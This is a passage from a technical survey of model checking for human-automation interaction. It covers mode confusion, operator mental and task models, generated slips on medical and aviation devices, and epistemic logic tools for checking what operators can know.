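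They tested the definition on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The check covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions, far more than Rushby's example. They found three confusions:

- The back of the chair swings out in a curve, so the chair may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head, for no reason that the user can see.
- The user believed that the wheels always straighten when the chair stops, but the chair lets the user turn them while it stands still.
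- The user can move the joystick again before feeling the chair respond to the previous command.

Bredereke and Lankenau removed all three confusions from the model by changing their assumptions about the user. They gave the user knowledge of the blind spot, corrected the belief about steering and assumed that the senses cause no noticeable delay. The final check found no more confusions, but that result applies to a better-informed user of the same wheelchair. For the blind spot, they also suggested adding a light that shows when the chair is avoiding an obstacle.

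### Full control and the smallest adequate picture

Sébastien Combéfis and colleagues defined a property called full control, which treats commands and observations differently. Take any sequence of commands and observations that is possible in both the machine and the operator's picture. Let m be a state the machine may be in after this sequence, and p the state of the picture. The picture gives full control if, in every such case,

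commands(m) = commands(p) and observations(m) ⊆ observations(p)

The operator must therefore know all the commands the machine will accept at that point, and must not expect it to accept any others. The operator must also be prepared for every observation the machine can produce next, but this condition is only an inclusion, because being prepared for an observation that never comes does no harm.

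This definition makes it possible to generate a picture from the machine by merging its states. A group of states can merge if they all accept the same commands and each event leads from the group into a single group. The states can merge even if an observation is possible in only some of them.

Take the landing gear with two lamps again, one for "up" and one for "locked". In this version the pilot can lower a raised gear and raise a locked one, but the gear accepts no command while it is moving. A main pump drives it, and the system may switch to a standby pump without any indication. The gear can be up, moving down, locked or moving up, on either pump, so the machine has eight states. The smallest picture that gives full control has three:

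| State in the picture | Machine states it covers | Commands | Observations to be ready for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up, on either pump | Lower | None |
| Moving | Moving down or up, on either pump | None | Either lamp lights |
| Locked | Locked, on either pump | Raise | None |

The pilot's picture can leave out the pump, since the pump doesn't affect what the pilot can do or see. The picture can also leave out the direction of movement, because no command depends on it and the lamps will show where the gear ends up. The three remaining states accept different commands, so they cannot be merged further.

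Now suppose the standby pump can lower the gear but not raise it. After the pilot lowers the gear and the second lamp lights, the pilot can raise it again only if the main pump is in use. The pilot sees the same events with either pump, so no picture of the machine can give full control. The designer must either add a light that shows which pump is in use or change the pumps.

A pilot can have full control without knowing everything the job requires. If the two pumps are again equally good but the pilot can reverse the gear while it is moving, the smallest picture shrinks to two states, one in which "raise" works and one in which "lower" works. The first covers both a locked gear and a gear still on its way down, which a pilot about to land must be able to tell apart. An analyst can keep them separate by using task classes like those of Degani and Heymann.

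Heymann and Degani had proposed a reduction of this kind, which merges states only within classes that the analyst supplies. Combéfis and Charles Pecheur automated the reduction without needing those classes, and later work used a machine-learning algorithm to build the smallest model. In 2016 Combéfis, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Pecheur published a method for automatically detecting potential automation surprises in models made with ADEPT, a NASA design tool. Michael Feary had already used ADEPT to study cockpit interfaces to an autopilot. The tool lets designers describe an interface in tables, without knowing formal modelling or programming. This lowers one practical barrier, since Bolton and colleagues note that interface designers do not normally build formal models.

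### Where the operator's picture comes from

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can directly observe a person's mental model. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, lack firm boundaries, and are hard for people to run in their heads. Bredereke and Lankenau add that users constantly learn and forget, and may believe one thing while acting on another. In their own study, they avoided the problem by taking the user's mental model from Lankenau, who could write it directly in their modelling language.

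Rushby replies that the analyst doesn't need any particular person's mental model, because a plausible one is enough to find bad designs. This is convincing when the search finds a disagreement. The MD-88 counterexample came from an invented mental model, but it closely matches what happened to a real crew. The reply is much weaker when the search finds nothing, because that result covers only operators who hold the mental model the analyst chose.

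Training material is one source of plausible pictures of the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau expect a picture based on it to be relevant to most users of a safety-critical system. However, Aviation Today reports that the MD-11 airliner's training material documented fewer than half of the rules that researchers had identified. A picture built from such material is likely to disagree with the aircraft in many places. Those disagreements would show what the manual leaves out, but not what experienced pilots have worked out for themselves. Rushby suggests checking operating manuals against the machine in this way, which tests the manual without any assumptions about what operators believe.

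A picture built from questionnaires is closer to what actual operators think. Crow and colleagues discussed building a model from questionnaire results, then simplifying or correcting it and rechecking it until it is the smallest model that avoids mode confusion. But operators differ. In the survey by Mauro and colleagues, some airline pilots could fully explain an automation surprise and others could not, so a single picture cannot represent both groups.

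Denis Javaux produced imperfect pictures of an autopilot without interviewing anyone. Javaux started from complete knowledge of the autopilot and weakened the rules that pilots seldom use, following a theory of how people learn from experience. The resulting pictures led to mode confusion in rare operating conditions. The method uses a theory of learning instead of guesses about individual pilots, so the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of that theory.

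The other main reply to the objection is to generate the smallest safe picture of the machine and teach it to operators, rather than ask what they believe. Butler and colleagues proposed a training display that shows the automation's internal modes changing as the pilot presses buttons, which would be a natural way to teach such a picture. But people do not necessarily keep the picture they have learned. Lankenau had seen the wheelchair's source code and used the chair extensively, yet still had the wrong idea about its steering. Teaching also requires the manufacturer to disclose how the machine works, since pilots cannot learn about a program like MCAS if nobody tells them it exists.

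A generated picture is more dependable as a specification for the display. If two situations must be distinct in the picture, the display must let the operator tell them apart, and the designer can check this without assuming anything about training or memory. Rushby also suggests measuring how hard a machine is to operate by the size of the simplest adequate picture. If even that picture needs a great many states, the designer should simplify the machine before asking anyone to learn it.

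## Checking procedures and slips with task models

A mental model describes what the operator expects the machine to do but not the operator's goal. A search based on a mental model therefore includes button presses that no operator trying to complete a task would make. A task model excludes these by restricting the operator to following a procedure, either correctly or with slips.

*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language for writing task models that a program can translate for a model checker. EOFM represents a task as a tree in which a goal divides into activities, then into smaller activities, and finally into actions, such as pressing a button. An activity can have a precondition that must be true before it starts, a repeat condition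 that must be true for the operator to do it again, and a completion condition that is true once the activity has achieved its purpose.

An ordering operator on each activity determines how many of its parts the person must carry out, and in what order:

| Ordering operator | What the person must carry out |
|---|---|
| ord | All the parts, in the order listed |
| and | All the parts, in any order |
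| or | At least one part |
| optor | Any number of parts, including none |
| xor | Exactly one part |
| sync | All the parts at the same moment |

The operators "and", "or" and "optor" each have a seq version, for parts that must come one at a time, and a par version, for parts that may overlap. These six versions and three other operators make nine.

Paper checklists often leave the order of steps open. *Using Model Checking to Explore Checklist-Guided Pilot Behavior* (Bolton and Bass, 2012) models a "Before Landing" checklist in which the pilot lowers the landing gear and then arms the spoilers, plates on the wings that reduce lift after touchdown. If the pilot arms them before the gear doors have fully opened, the spoilers can deploy in the air. The doors take about ten seconds to open, and the gear is down before they finish, so the pilot may see three green gear lights before it is safe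 to arm the spoilers. To write this checklist in EOFM, the analyst has to decide whether the two steps may overlap and what the pilot must see before starting the second.

The choice of ordering operator also affects the size of the model. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, tested a procedure of 24 actions. The model had 102 states when the actions came in a fixed order, about 436 million when they came one at a time in any order, and about 565 billion when they could overlap.

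### Setting the delay on a pain pump

A patient-controlled analgesia pump gives a patient a dose of painkiller on request, within limits that a nurse has programmed. One limit is the minimum delay between doses. In Bolton's task model, the nurse sets it as follows:

| Activity | Parts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Set the delay | Change the value, then accept it (ord) | Starts when the display asks for the delay; complete when the display moves on |
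| Change the value | At least one of: press "up"; press "left" or "right"; press "clear" (or, one at a time) | Starts and repeats while the displayed value differs from the prescription; complete when they match |
| Accept the value | Press "enter" (ord) | None |

The "up" button changes the digit at the cursor, "left" and "right" move the cursor, and "clear" sets the value to zero.

Each activity and action is always in one of three states: Ready, Executing or Done. Suppose the prescribed delay is 10 minutes and the pump shows 00, with the cursor under the first digit. When the display prompts for the delay, "set the delay" moves from Ready to Executing. The fixed order allows only "change the value" to start, and it starts because 00 is not 10. The nurse may now press any of the four buttons, and the checker explores every possible press. If the nurse presses "up", the value becomes 10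 and the activity can move to Done. If the nurse presses "clear", the value stays at 00 and the activity repeats. Once the value is right, the nurse presses "enter", the display moves on and the whole task is Done. If the pump had shown 10 from the start, "change the value" would have gone straight from Ready to Done.

A translator program turns this tree into code for SAL, a set of model-checking tools. The program gives each activity and action a variable for its state and writes the rules for changing state as transitions. The analyst combines this code with separate models of the operator's goal (here the prescription), the display and buttons, the automation and, where it matters, the surroundings. Two more variables make the operator and the interface take turns, so the modelled nurse never presses a button before the pump is ready.

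### A correct procedure that runs a red light

A task model can expose a hazard even when the operator makes no slip. Bolton and colleagues modelled a driver with cruise control approaching a traffic light, and checked whether the car could ever enter the junction on red. They found a counterexample in which the driver follows the procedure throughout. The driver sets the cruise control to a moderate speed, then accelerates to let a merging car in behind. When the light turns yellow, the driver releases the accelerator, feels the car slow down and lets it roll, expecting it to stop. But the car slows only to its cruising speed and crosses the junction on red.

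The only sign that this car's cruise control is on is that the car holds its speed with the pedal released. When the team added an indicator light and had the driver check it before rolling to a stop, the property held. The failure depends on the driver forgetting about the cruise control. EOFM can use a variable to represent the driver's memory that it is on, but the team points out that modeling a driver who always remembered would have hidden the problem.

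### The analgesia pump study

The cruise-control model has only three speeds and seven distances. Real devices are harder to model, as Bolton and Ellen Bass found with the Baxter Ipump, a hospital analgesia pump with eight buttons, a small screen and a key lock. *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System* describes the first phase of their work, in which they modelled the pump with an operator who could press any button at any time. In the second phase, they replaced this operator with a task model based on the pump's manual and training materials.

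Bolton reports two checks for these models. The first property was that the pump never delivers treatment as prescribed, so that the counterexample would show how to enter a prescription. The second was a safety property, that a patient can never request doses with no delay between them. The team expected the second property to be true, and confirming it would require searching every reachable state.

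Neither check finished on the first model. SAL's checker first converts the model into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents many states at once. The conversion took more than 24 hours, and the search then ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. The main cause was state explosion, because a nurse can enter many values, such as doses, flow rates and delays, each with a wide range.

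Some of the repairs affected only the way the model represented numbers. The team removed a duplicate copy of each value, replaced decimals with whole numbers, and lowered the upper limit of each value from 99,999 to the most the pump would accept. These changes made the conversion faster. Other repairs removed parts of the nurse's job from the analysis:

- The pump no longer offered a choice of units, so the team could not study a nurse choosing the wrong one.
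- It no longer modelled the delivery of fluid while the nurse clears air from the tube or gives an initial dose.
- It had no lock or security code.
- Its screen no longer went blank after three seconds without input, and it no longer warned that someone had left it in programming mode, so the team could not study how nurses respond to either.
- The nurse had only four possible prescriptions to enter.

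Even then, the checker took 5.9 hours to find one way of entering a prescription, including 5.4 hours on the conversion. The safety check ran out of memory again. The team therefore reduced the pump to two values, the dose and the delay, with two digits each. This allowed a more realistic set of prescriptions, with 99 doses and five delays, but the model now described only the most basic kind of analgesia pump.

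| Model | Operator | Finding a way to enter a prescription | Checking the safety property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pump | Presses any button | No result | Out of memory |
| Reduced pump | Presses any button | 5.9 hours | Out of memory |
| Basic pump | Presses any button | 6 seconds | True: 129 seconds, 78.8 billion states |
| Basic pump | Follows the task model | 57 seconds | True: 10.6 hours, 1.5 billion states |

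Adding the task model cut the number of states by 98%, because a nurse who follows the procedure reaches far fewer situations than one who may press anything. But the safety check took almost 300 times as long. The task model added 48 variables, and the search had to go 437 steps deep instead of 259. This kind of checker works on whole sets of states, so its running time can depend more on how compactly it can represent them than on how many there are.

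The extra ten hours added no assurance about this property, which already held whatever the nurse pressed. A task model is worth the extra time for properties that an unrestricted operator would violate, such as the requirement that the pump deliver only what the doctor prescribed.

The study found no fault in the pump's interface, so it is mainly evidence about how large a model can be checked. In 2011, Bolton and colleagues described an abstracted model of this pump as a reasonable upper bound on what a high-end desktop computer could handle. Computers have improved since then, but each extra digit in a value still multiplies its possible settings by ten.

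### Generating slips

Analysts at first added errors to task models by hand where they expected trouble, which could not reveal the effects of unexpected errors. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes a program that adds errors automatically. The program replaces every action in the procedure with a small structure that also lets the operator omit the action, repeat it, or do something else before, after or instead of it. A counter tracks the errors, up to a maximum that the analyst sets. Doing steps in the wrong order is a combination of these errors. For example, swapping two steps counts as two errors because the operator does each step in place of the other. The method does not cover timing errors, such as acting too early.

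The team tried this on a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25. Its x-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times that of its electron mode and needs a spreader in the beam's path. The checker established in under a second, after visiting 1,648 states, that the machine never fires the x-ray beam without the spreader if the operator follows the procedure. When the operator was allowed one error, it found a violation in 44 seconds. The violation is possible because, in the model, the beam stays at its old power for a moment after the operator switches modes.

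On a device with eight buttons, a single error at one step can take 23 forms, because the operator can omit the step, repeat it, or press one of seven wrong buttons before, after or instead of the right one. In tests allowing up to eight errors, the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors. The largest test ran out of memory on a procedure of only two actions, with 16 actions available to the operator.

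In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass reduced this growth by placing errors at the level of activities. They followed the psychologist James Reason's account of slips, in which a person knows the procedure but departs from it after failing to notice something. In their model, the human operator misjudges one of an activity's conditions. In the table, "start" and "end" mean that the ordering operators allow the activity to start or end at that point.

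| Slip | Change of state | When it is correct | When it is a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (skips the activity) | Ready to Done | start ∧ complete | start ∧ ¬complete |
| Omission (stops too early) | Executing to Done | end ∧ complete | end ∧ ¬complete |
| Repetition | Executing to Executing | end ∧ repeat ∧ ¬complete | end ∧ ¬(repeat ∧ ¬complete) |
| Intrusion | Ready to Executing | start ∧ precondition ∧ ¬complete | start ∧ ¬(precondition ∧ ¬complete) |

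One slip can now skip a whole activity, however many button presses it contains. In tests on small procedures with up to 16 slips, the number of states grew linearly. Unlike the older method, however, this one cannot reverse steps that have a fixed order.

Bolton and Bass then modeled the analgesia pump again, recording each value only as correct or incorrect. This let them add a third value, a limit on the total dose per hour, but the model cannot distinguish a tenfold overdose from a tiny discrepancy. They checked that all three values match the prescription whenever the pump delivers treatment.

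| Version | Slips allowed | Result | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | Safe | 4,072,083 | 2 min 46 s |
| Original | 1 | Wrong delay | 1,591,373 | 1 min 10 s |
| Pump requires a review | 1 | Safe | 43,033,617 | 23 min 41 s |
| Procedure requires a review | 1 | Safe | 44,532,648 | 30 min 14 s |
| Pump requires a review | 2 | Wrong delay | 85,868,280 | 24 min |
| Procedure requires a review | 2 | Wrong delay | 5,478,564 | 1 min 55 s |

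With one slip allowed, the nurse skips "change the value" for the delay and presses "enter" on the wrong number. Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. In one, the pump does not start until the nurse has reviewed the prescription. In the other, for hospitals that cannot alter their pumps, the written procedure requires the review. Each remedy protects against any single slip, but not against two. The nurse overlooks the delay again during the review with the altered pump, and starts treatment without any review under the altered procedure.

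Some searches stopped when they found a failure, so their state counts cannot be compared with those of the complete searches. Between the complete searches, allowing one slip raised the count about tenfold, although the added review may account for part of the increase.

The two-slip results in the table come from a second attempt. In the first, the nurse mistook the delay-setting screen for the one that offers to start treatment. Bolton and Bass judged this slip unrealistic, deleted it from the model and ran the checks again. Each run returns only one counterexample, so analysts can use the same technique to look for further problems. But a later "safe" result does not cover the deleted slips, so analysts should list them with the result.

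The method also leaves out what Reason calls mistakes, in which the operator has misunderstood the procedure and carries out the wrong plan as intended. And the modelled operator can get stuck after a slip, because EOFM has no way to represent an operator abandoning a task or resuming it later, as a real nurse would.

The two generators define errors differently, one by what an observer would see and the other by a lapse of attention. In *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, Bolton (2017) introduced a classification based on the task. In *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior*, Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019) used it to build a generator in which errors appear as departures from the task model. An analyst can then, in principle, treat a wrong button and a skipped activity in the same way. They report that the method could find both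 known and unknown failures.

### Why the nurse skips the step

The model includes no cause for a generated slip, so the checker can show that skipping the delay is dangerous but not why a nurse would skip it. Cognitive models start from possible causes. Ann Blandford, Paul Curzon and colleagues gave the modelled operator goals, the information on the device's display and beliefs about the device, and had the operator choose actions to serve those goals. According to Bolton and colleagues, such models can produce omissions, repetitions and steps in the wrong order without the analyst adding them to the procedure.

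Curzon and Blandford used this approach to study post-completion errors, in which a person achieves the main goal and forgets a remaining step. For example, a customer at a vending machine may take the chocolate and walk away without the change. A slip generator would include this omission along with many others. A cognitive model also explains that the customer leaves because they already have what they came for, which suggests that the machine should return the change before the chocolate.

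Rimvydas Rukšėnas and colleagues added the effects of salience (how strongly a cue draws attention) and cognitive load. Others have modelled habituation and impatience. Antonio Cerone, Peter Lindsay and Simon Connelly used a cognitive model of an air traffic controller to check whether a list of failure patterns, drawn up from simulator experiments, covered every way the modelled controller could fail. The check revealed a pattern that the analysis of the experiments had missed.

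A cognitive model misses any error whose mechanism the analyst has left out. A slip generator can include a skipped step whatever its cause, but it also produces errors that hardly anyone would make, such as confusing two quite different screens. Generated slips are therefore better for finding out how many errors a design can tolerate. A cognitive model is more useful for deciding where to put a warning or how to order the steps, provided its assumptions hold for the people who will use the device. In practice, human factors engineers routinely write task models, but few build cognitive ones.

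### Adding probabilities

Limiting the number of slips is a crude way to separate likely failures from unlikely ones, because two common slips may occur together more often than a single rare one. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, added error probabilities to the analysis. Their method uses PRISM, a model checker that can calculate how likely a model is to reach a given state, not just whether it can.

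A probabilistic checker could estimate how many errors would get past the pump's compulsory review. Suppose a nurse forgets to change the delay once in 100 prescriptions, and a hospital programs 20,000 prescriptions a year. Without a review, 200 patients a year get the wrong delay. If the nurse also has a one in 100 chance of overlooking the error during the review, independent of the first slip, the number falls to two. But a nurse who was tired or in a hurry the first time probably still is a minute later. If the chance of overlooking the error in the review is one in five, the number is 40. The checker can calculate either figure, but only observation of nurses at work can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

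## Building and checking a model of what the operator knows

A nurse reviewing a prescription can catch a wrong delay only if the screen looks different than it would with the right one. Task models can represent a nurse who overlooks the delay, but they do not test whether the display shows it. If it did not, even a careful nurse would miss the error. To find such gaps, an analyst needs a model of what the operator can see and an algorithm that computes from it what the operator can know.

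### Interpreted systems

The usual model is an interpreted system. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, build one from these parts:

- Each agent has a set of local states. So does the environment, which covers everything else in the model.
- A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment.
- Each agent has a set of actions and a protocol, which lists the actions it may take in each local state.
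- A transition function gives the next global state, based on the current one and the actions that the agents and the environment take.
- A valuation lists the basic facts that are true in each global state.

In the gear model, the pilot is the only agent. The pilot's local state is whether the lamp is on or off, the environment's is the gear position, and (off, in transit) is one of the three reachable global states. The pilot cannot tell two global states apart if the pilot's local state is the same in both, so the analyst does not have to list the confusable states separately.

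When the model includes several people, an analyst can also ask what they know as a group. Each operator below is true in a global state g if p holds in every reachable state g′ that meets the condition. The E here differs from the E that means "on at least one path".

| Operator | Meaning | Condition on g′ |
|---|---|---|
| K_i p | Agent i knows p | i cannot tell g′ from g |
| E_Γ p | Everyone in group Γ knows p | At least one member cannot tell g′ from g |
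| D_Γ p | p is distributed knowledge: the members would know it if they pooled their information | No member can tell g′ from g |
| C_Γ p | p is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on | A chain of states links g to g′, and at each link some member cannot tell the two states apart |

(The condition that Lomuscio and Penczek print for distributed knowledge is really the one for "everyone knows", but their algorithm uses the correct one.)

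Suppose the captain can see only the lamp for "up" and the first officer only a lamp for "locked". While the gear is moving, both lamps are dark. The captain knows only that the gear is not up, and the first officer only that it is not locked, but they have distributed knowledge that it is in transit. When the gear is up, both pilots know that it is not locked, but this is not common knowledge, because the first officer cannot rule out that the gear is in transit, in which case the captain would not know whether it had locked. If both pilots could see both lamps, everything they knew about the gear's position would be common knowledge.

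All four operators assume logical omniscience, meaning that agents draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2015) adds degrees of belief to the same models, with a degree of 1 equivalent to K.

### Checking the gear lamp by hand

The standard algorithm for CTLK starts with the innermost parts of a formula and works outwards, computing the set of reachable states in which each part is true. To find where the pilot knows p, it takes the states where p is false and adds every state that looks the same to the pilot as one of them. The pilot knows p in the remaining reachable states. Raimondi points out that this is the calculation for AX, with "looks the same as" in place of "can lead to".

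The table applies the algorithm to the earlier requirement AG (gear = locked ⇒ K (gear = locked)).

| Step | One lamp | Two lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the reachable states | up, in transit, locked | up, in transit, locked |
| Group the states that look alike | {up}, {in transit, locked} | {up}, {in transit}, {locked} |
| Find where the gear is not locked | up, in transit | up, in transit |
| Add the states that look like one of these | up, in transit, locked | up, in transit |
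| Find where K (gear = locked) is true | nowhere | locked |
| Find where the gear is locked and the pilot does not know it | locked | nowhere |
| Find the states from which some path leads there | up, in transit, locked | none |
| Result in the starting state, up | False | True |

The counterexample for one lamp consists of two runs. In the first, the gear goes from up to in transit to locked, where the failure occurs. The second ends with the gear still in transit, which the pilot cannot rule out. An analyst needs both runs to understand why the pilot does not know that the gear is locked.

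The algorithm must find the reachable states before it groups them. If it used all six combinations of gear and lamp, a lit lamp would be compatible with every gear position, and the pilot would not know that the gear was up even when it was.

For common knowledge, the algorithm repeats the step that adds look-alike states until it finds no more. Suppose the captain and the first officer have one lamp each, and the fact to check is that the gear is not locked. The search starts from "locked", where the fact is false. The captain cannot tell "locked" from "in transit", so the search adds "in transit". The first officer cannot tell "in transit" from "up", so it adds "up" as well. The search has then reached all three states, so the fact is not common knowledge in any of them.

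### What the pilot remembers

The result of a knowledge check depends heavily on what the analyst puts in the operator's local state. So far the pilot's local state has contained only the present display. *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, compares this assumption with two others. The local state of an agent with a clock contains the present observation and the time, while that of an agent with perfect recall contains the complete sequence of its observations, one for each step.

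To work out what a pilot with perfect recall knows about the gear, keep a set of the positions that fit everything the pilot has seen, and update it at each reading:

1. At the start the lamp is on and the set is {up}.
2. When the lamp goes dark, the set becomes {in transit}, because a raised gear cannot lock in a single step.
3. At the next dark reading it becomes {in transit, locked}, and further dark readings leave it unchanged.
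4. If the lamp comes on again, the set returns to {up}.

The set {locked} never occurs, so even a pilot who remembers everything never knows that the gear is locked. Memory does tell the pilot something about a moving gear:

| Pilot's local state | When the pilot knows the gear is in transit | When the pilot knows the gear is locked |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp now | Never | Never |
| The lamp now and the number of steps since the start | One step after the start, if the lamp is dark | Never |
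| Every lamp reading so far | Whenever the lamp has just gone dark | Never |

Memory matters more if the gear cannot jam and always spends exactly one step in transit. A pilot whose local state contains only the current lamp reading still never knows that the gear is locked, but a pilot with perfect recall knows it at the second dark reading in a row. This pilot no longer knows it at the third, because the gear may have unlocked in the meantime. If only the lever can unlock the gear, adding the pilot's lever movements to the local state solves this problem too.

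Adding information to the local state can only increase what the pilot knows about the machine. An analyst can therefore start with the two extremes, perfect recall and no memory beyond the present display. If the pilot lacks a fact even with perfect recall, the designer must change the display or the machine. If the pilot knows the fact from the present display alone, the result does not depend on memory. If the pilot knows it only with perfect recall, the analyst needs evidence about what people in that job actually remember.

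Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, assume that each agent remembers a fixed number of its most recent local states. This intermediate assumption is closer to a human operator's memory than perfect recall is, although people do not forget on such a regular schedule.

### Lamps that may be broken

An analyst should also check what the pilot knows when a lamp may be faulty. Ezekiel and Lomuscio wrote a program that adds faults to models for MCMAS, a model checker for CTLK (*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, 2009). The program can make a variable stick at its current value, take the opposite value or change at random. It also adds an agent that controls when the fault occurs. They suggest formulas of the form AG (¬fault ⇒ p) to check only the runs without a fault.

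That restriction is not enough when p contains K. Suppose the lamp for "locked" can stick on. The requirement that the pilot know when the gear is locked then fails even in runs where the lamp works, because K ranges over every reachable state, including the faulty ones, and in some of those the lamp is lit while the gear is still moving.

Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems*, use an operator for what an agent knows assuming that some component works correctly. For the lamp, it amounts to K (¬fault ⇒ gear = locked). The pilot does know this when the second lamp is lit. Analysts who report such a result should also state the assumption, because a real pilot may have no way to confirm that the lamp is working.

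### Coming to know about a fault

Diagnosability is the property that an observer can always come to know that a fault has occurred. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, express it for an observer with perfect recall. In linear-time notation, their formula is

G (fault ⇒ F[0,D] K P fault)

Here G means "always", F[0,D] means "within D steps" and P means "now or at some earlier step". The formula requires that within D steps of any fault, the observer knows that a fault has occurred. Bollig and colleagues prove that it is true exactly when someone could build an alarm for the system that never sounds without a fault and is always on from D steps after one. They give three small examples:

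| What the observer sees | When the observer knows of the fault |
|---|---|
| The same reading with or without a fault | Never |
| The normal reading disappears for the one step in which the fault occurs | At once |
| A new reading replaces the normal one at some unpredictable time after the fault | Eventually, but no fixed D is long enough |

In the second system, an operator with perfect recall keeps the knowledge after the reading returns to normal. An operator who relies only on the present display would lose it, as would happen with a warning light that flashes once.

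The gear with two lamps shows how the display and memory can both be necessary. Suppose a healthy gear never spends more than two steps in a row in transit, while a jammed gear stays there. A pilot with perfect recall knows about the jam at the third consecutive reading with both lamps dark, at most two steps after it happens. With only one lamp, this pilot would never know, because a locked gear can look the same as a jammed one. Two lamps aren't enough for a pilot without memory, since both are also dark during a normal extension. The designer can instead have the machine count the readings and turn on a warning light at the third dark one in a row.

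Raimondi and colleagues checked a stricter property, with no delay allowed, on a circuit from Livingstone, a health-monitoring system that NASA developed for spacecraft and other equipment. The circuit has a power source, LEDs and several circuit breakers. One diagnosing agent observes the source's output and another observes the LEDs. The formula requires them to have distributed knowledge, at every moment, of whether the circuit is faulty. The formula was false because a breaker that is off can look the same as a broken one.

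Raimondi and colleagues compared this check with an older method that needs only CTL. In the older method, the analyst builds two copies of the system, forces their visible variables to stay equal, and checks whether one copy can be faulty while the other is healthy. They report that the knowledge check took 2.39 seconds and used 90 yes-or-no variables in MCMAS, while the two-copy check took 10.47 seconds and used 235 in NuSMV. These results are not directly comparable, because the diagnosing agents in MCMAS have no memory, while two copies that match at every step represent an observer with perfect recall.

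### How hard the checks are

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed for a check grows with the size of the model and the formula. This growth depends heavily on whether the model lists every state explicitly or describes the states compactly, like the short programs analysts write in practice.

CTLK checking takes polynomial time for explicit models and operators without memory. *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications* (Lomuscio and Raimondi, 2006) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for compact models, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the program, though the time may grow exponentially. The proof uses a procedure that goes through the states one at a time without storing the whole model. Checking CTL alone is already PSPACE-complete on compact models, so adding K does not move the problem to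 a harder class.

Perfect recall can be much harder. The table shows the main results. "LTL with K" allows knowledge operators inside linear-time formulas.

| What agents remember | Formulas | Complexity | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation | CTLK, compact models | PSPACE-complete | Lomuscio and Raimondi |
| Present observation, with or without a clock | LTL with K and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Engelhardt and colleagues |
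| A fixed number of recent states | CTLK without common knowledge, compact models | PSPACE-complete | Belardinelli and colleagues |
| Everything, one agent | LTL with K | PSPACE-complete | Engelhardt and colleagues |
| Everything | LTL with K, past operators and deadlines, but no knowledge about another agent's knowledge | EXPSPACE-complete | Bollig and colleagues |
| Everything, two or more agents | LTL with K | Decidable but nonelementary | van der Meyden and Shilov |
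| Everything, two or more agents | LTL with K and common knowledge | Undecidable | van der Meyden and Shilov |

EXPSPACE means that the memory needed for the check grows at most exponentially. Nonelementary means that no fixed number of nested exponentials limits the growth. In van der Meyden and Shilov's algorithm, each further level of nested knowledge adds an exponential. For a model of size 10, the quantity that governs the memory is 10 for a formula without K, 1,024 for one level of knowledge, and a number with 309 digits for two levels, such as what one pilot knows about another's knowledge. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer every case. In their conclusion, Belardinelli and colleagues describe perfect recall with two agents as undecidable without qualification, but this is true only when the formulas include common knowledge.

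These results are fairly encouraging for a single operator at a display, since most questions about one person avoid the nonelementary cases. But Engelhardt and colleagues warn that checking knowledge can take more computation than checking temporal properties, even when the problem is in PSPACE. The time needed to check a fixed LTL formula grows in proportion to the number of states. With K and perfect recall, checking even a fixed formula can be PSPACE-hard in the size of the model. Some cases with several agents are easier than the table suggests. Engelhardt and colleagues found that checking with perfect recall stays in PSPACE if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio showed that, for a logic of knowledge and past time, what they call positive specifications can be checked in time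 polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

### The tools

The open-source tool MCMAS takes a text description of each agent's variables, actions, protocol and rules for changing state. It checks CTL formulas with all four knowledge operators, as well as formulas about what groups of agents can achieve. Its agents have no memory beyond their variables. MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, and Lomuscio and Penczek report that it can usually handle up to about 10¹² reachable states.

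To check the gear in MCMAS, an analyst can model the gear and the pilot as separate agents. Agents can respond to each other's actions but cannot read each other's variables, so the pilot's lamp variable has to change in the same step as the gear. If it changes one step late, the model includes a state where the gear is moving and the lamp is still lit, so the pilot can no longer know from a lit lamp that the gear is up.

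MCK accepts a wider range of formulas and lets the analyst choose whether an agent's knowledge is based on its present observation, that observation and a clock, or perfect recall of all its observations. In 2020 Belardinelli and colleagues reported that MCK supported perfect recall for only one agent, so this option can handle the gear example but not a crew of several operators.

VerICS, which can also model continuous time, turns the question into a logical formula for a satisfiability solver. Its bounded method searches for a failure on paths of one step, then two, and so on. For the one-lamp cockpit, it would find nothing at one step. At two steps it would find the path from up to locked, and another path from the start to a state with the same lamp and an unlocked gear. Bounded checking suits short counterexamples in very large models. Finding nothing proves that the property holds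 only if the paths are long enough to cover the whole model. Lomuscio and Penczek report that decision diagrams do better on complex formulas in models with roughly a million to ten billion reachable states.

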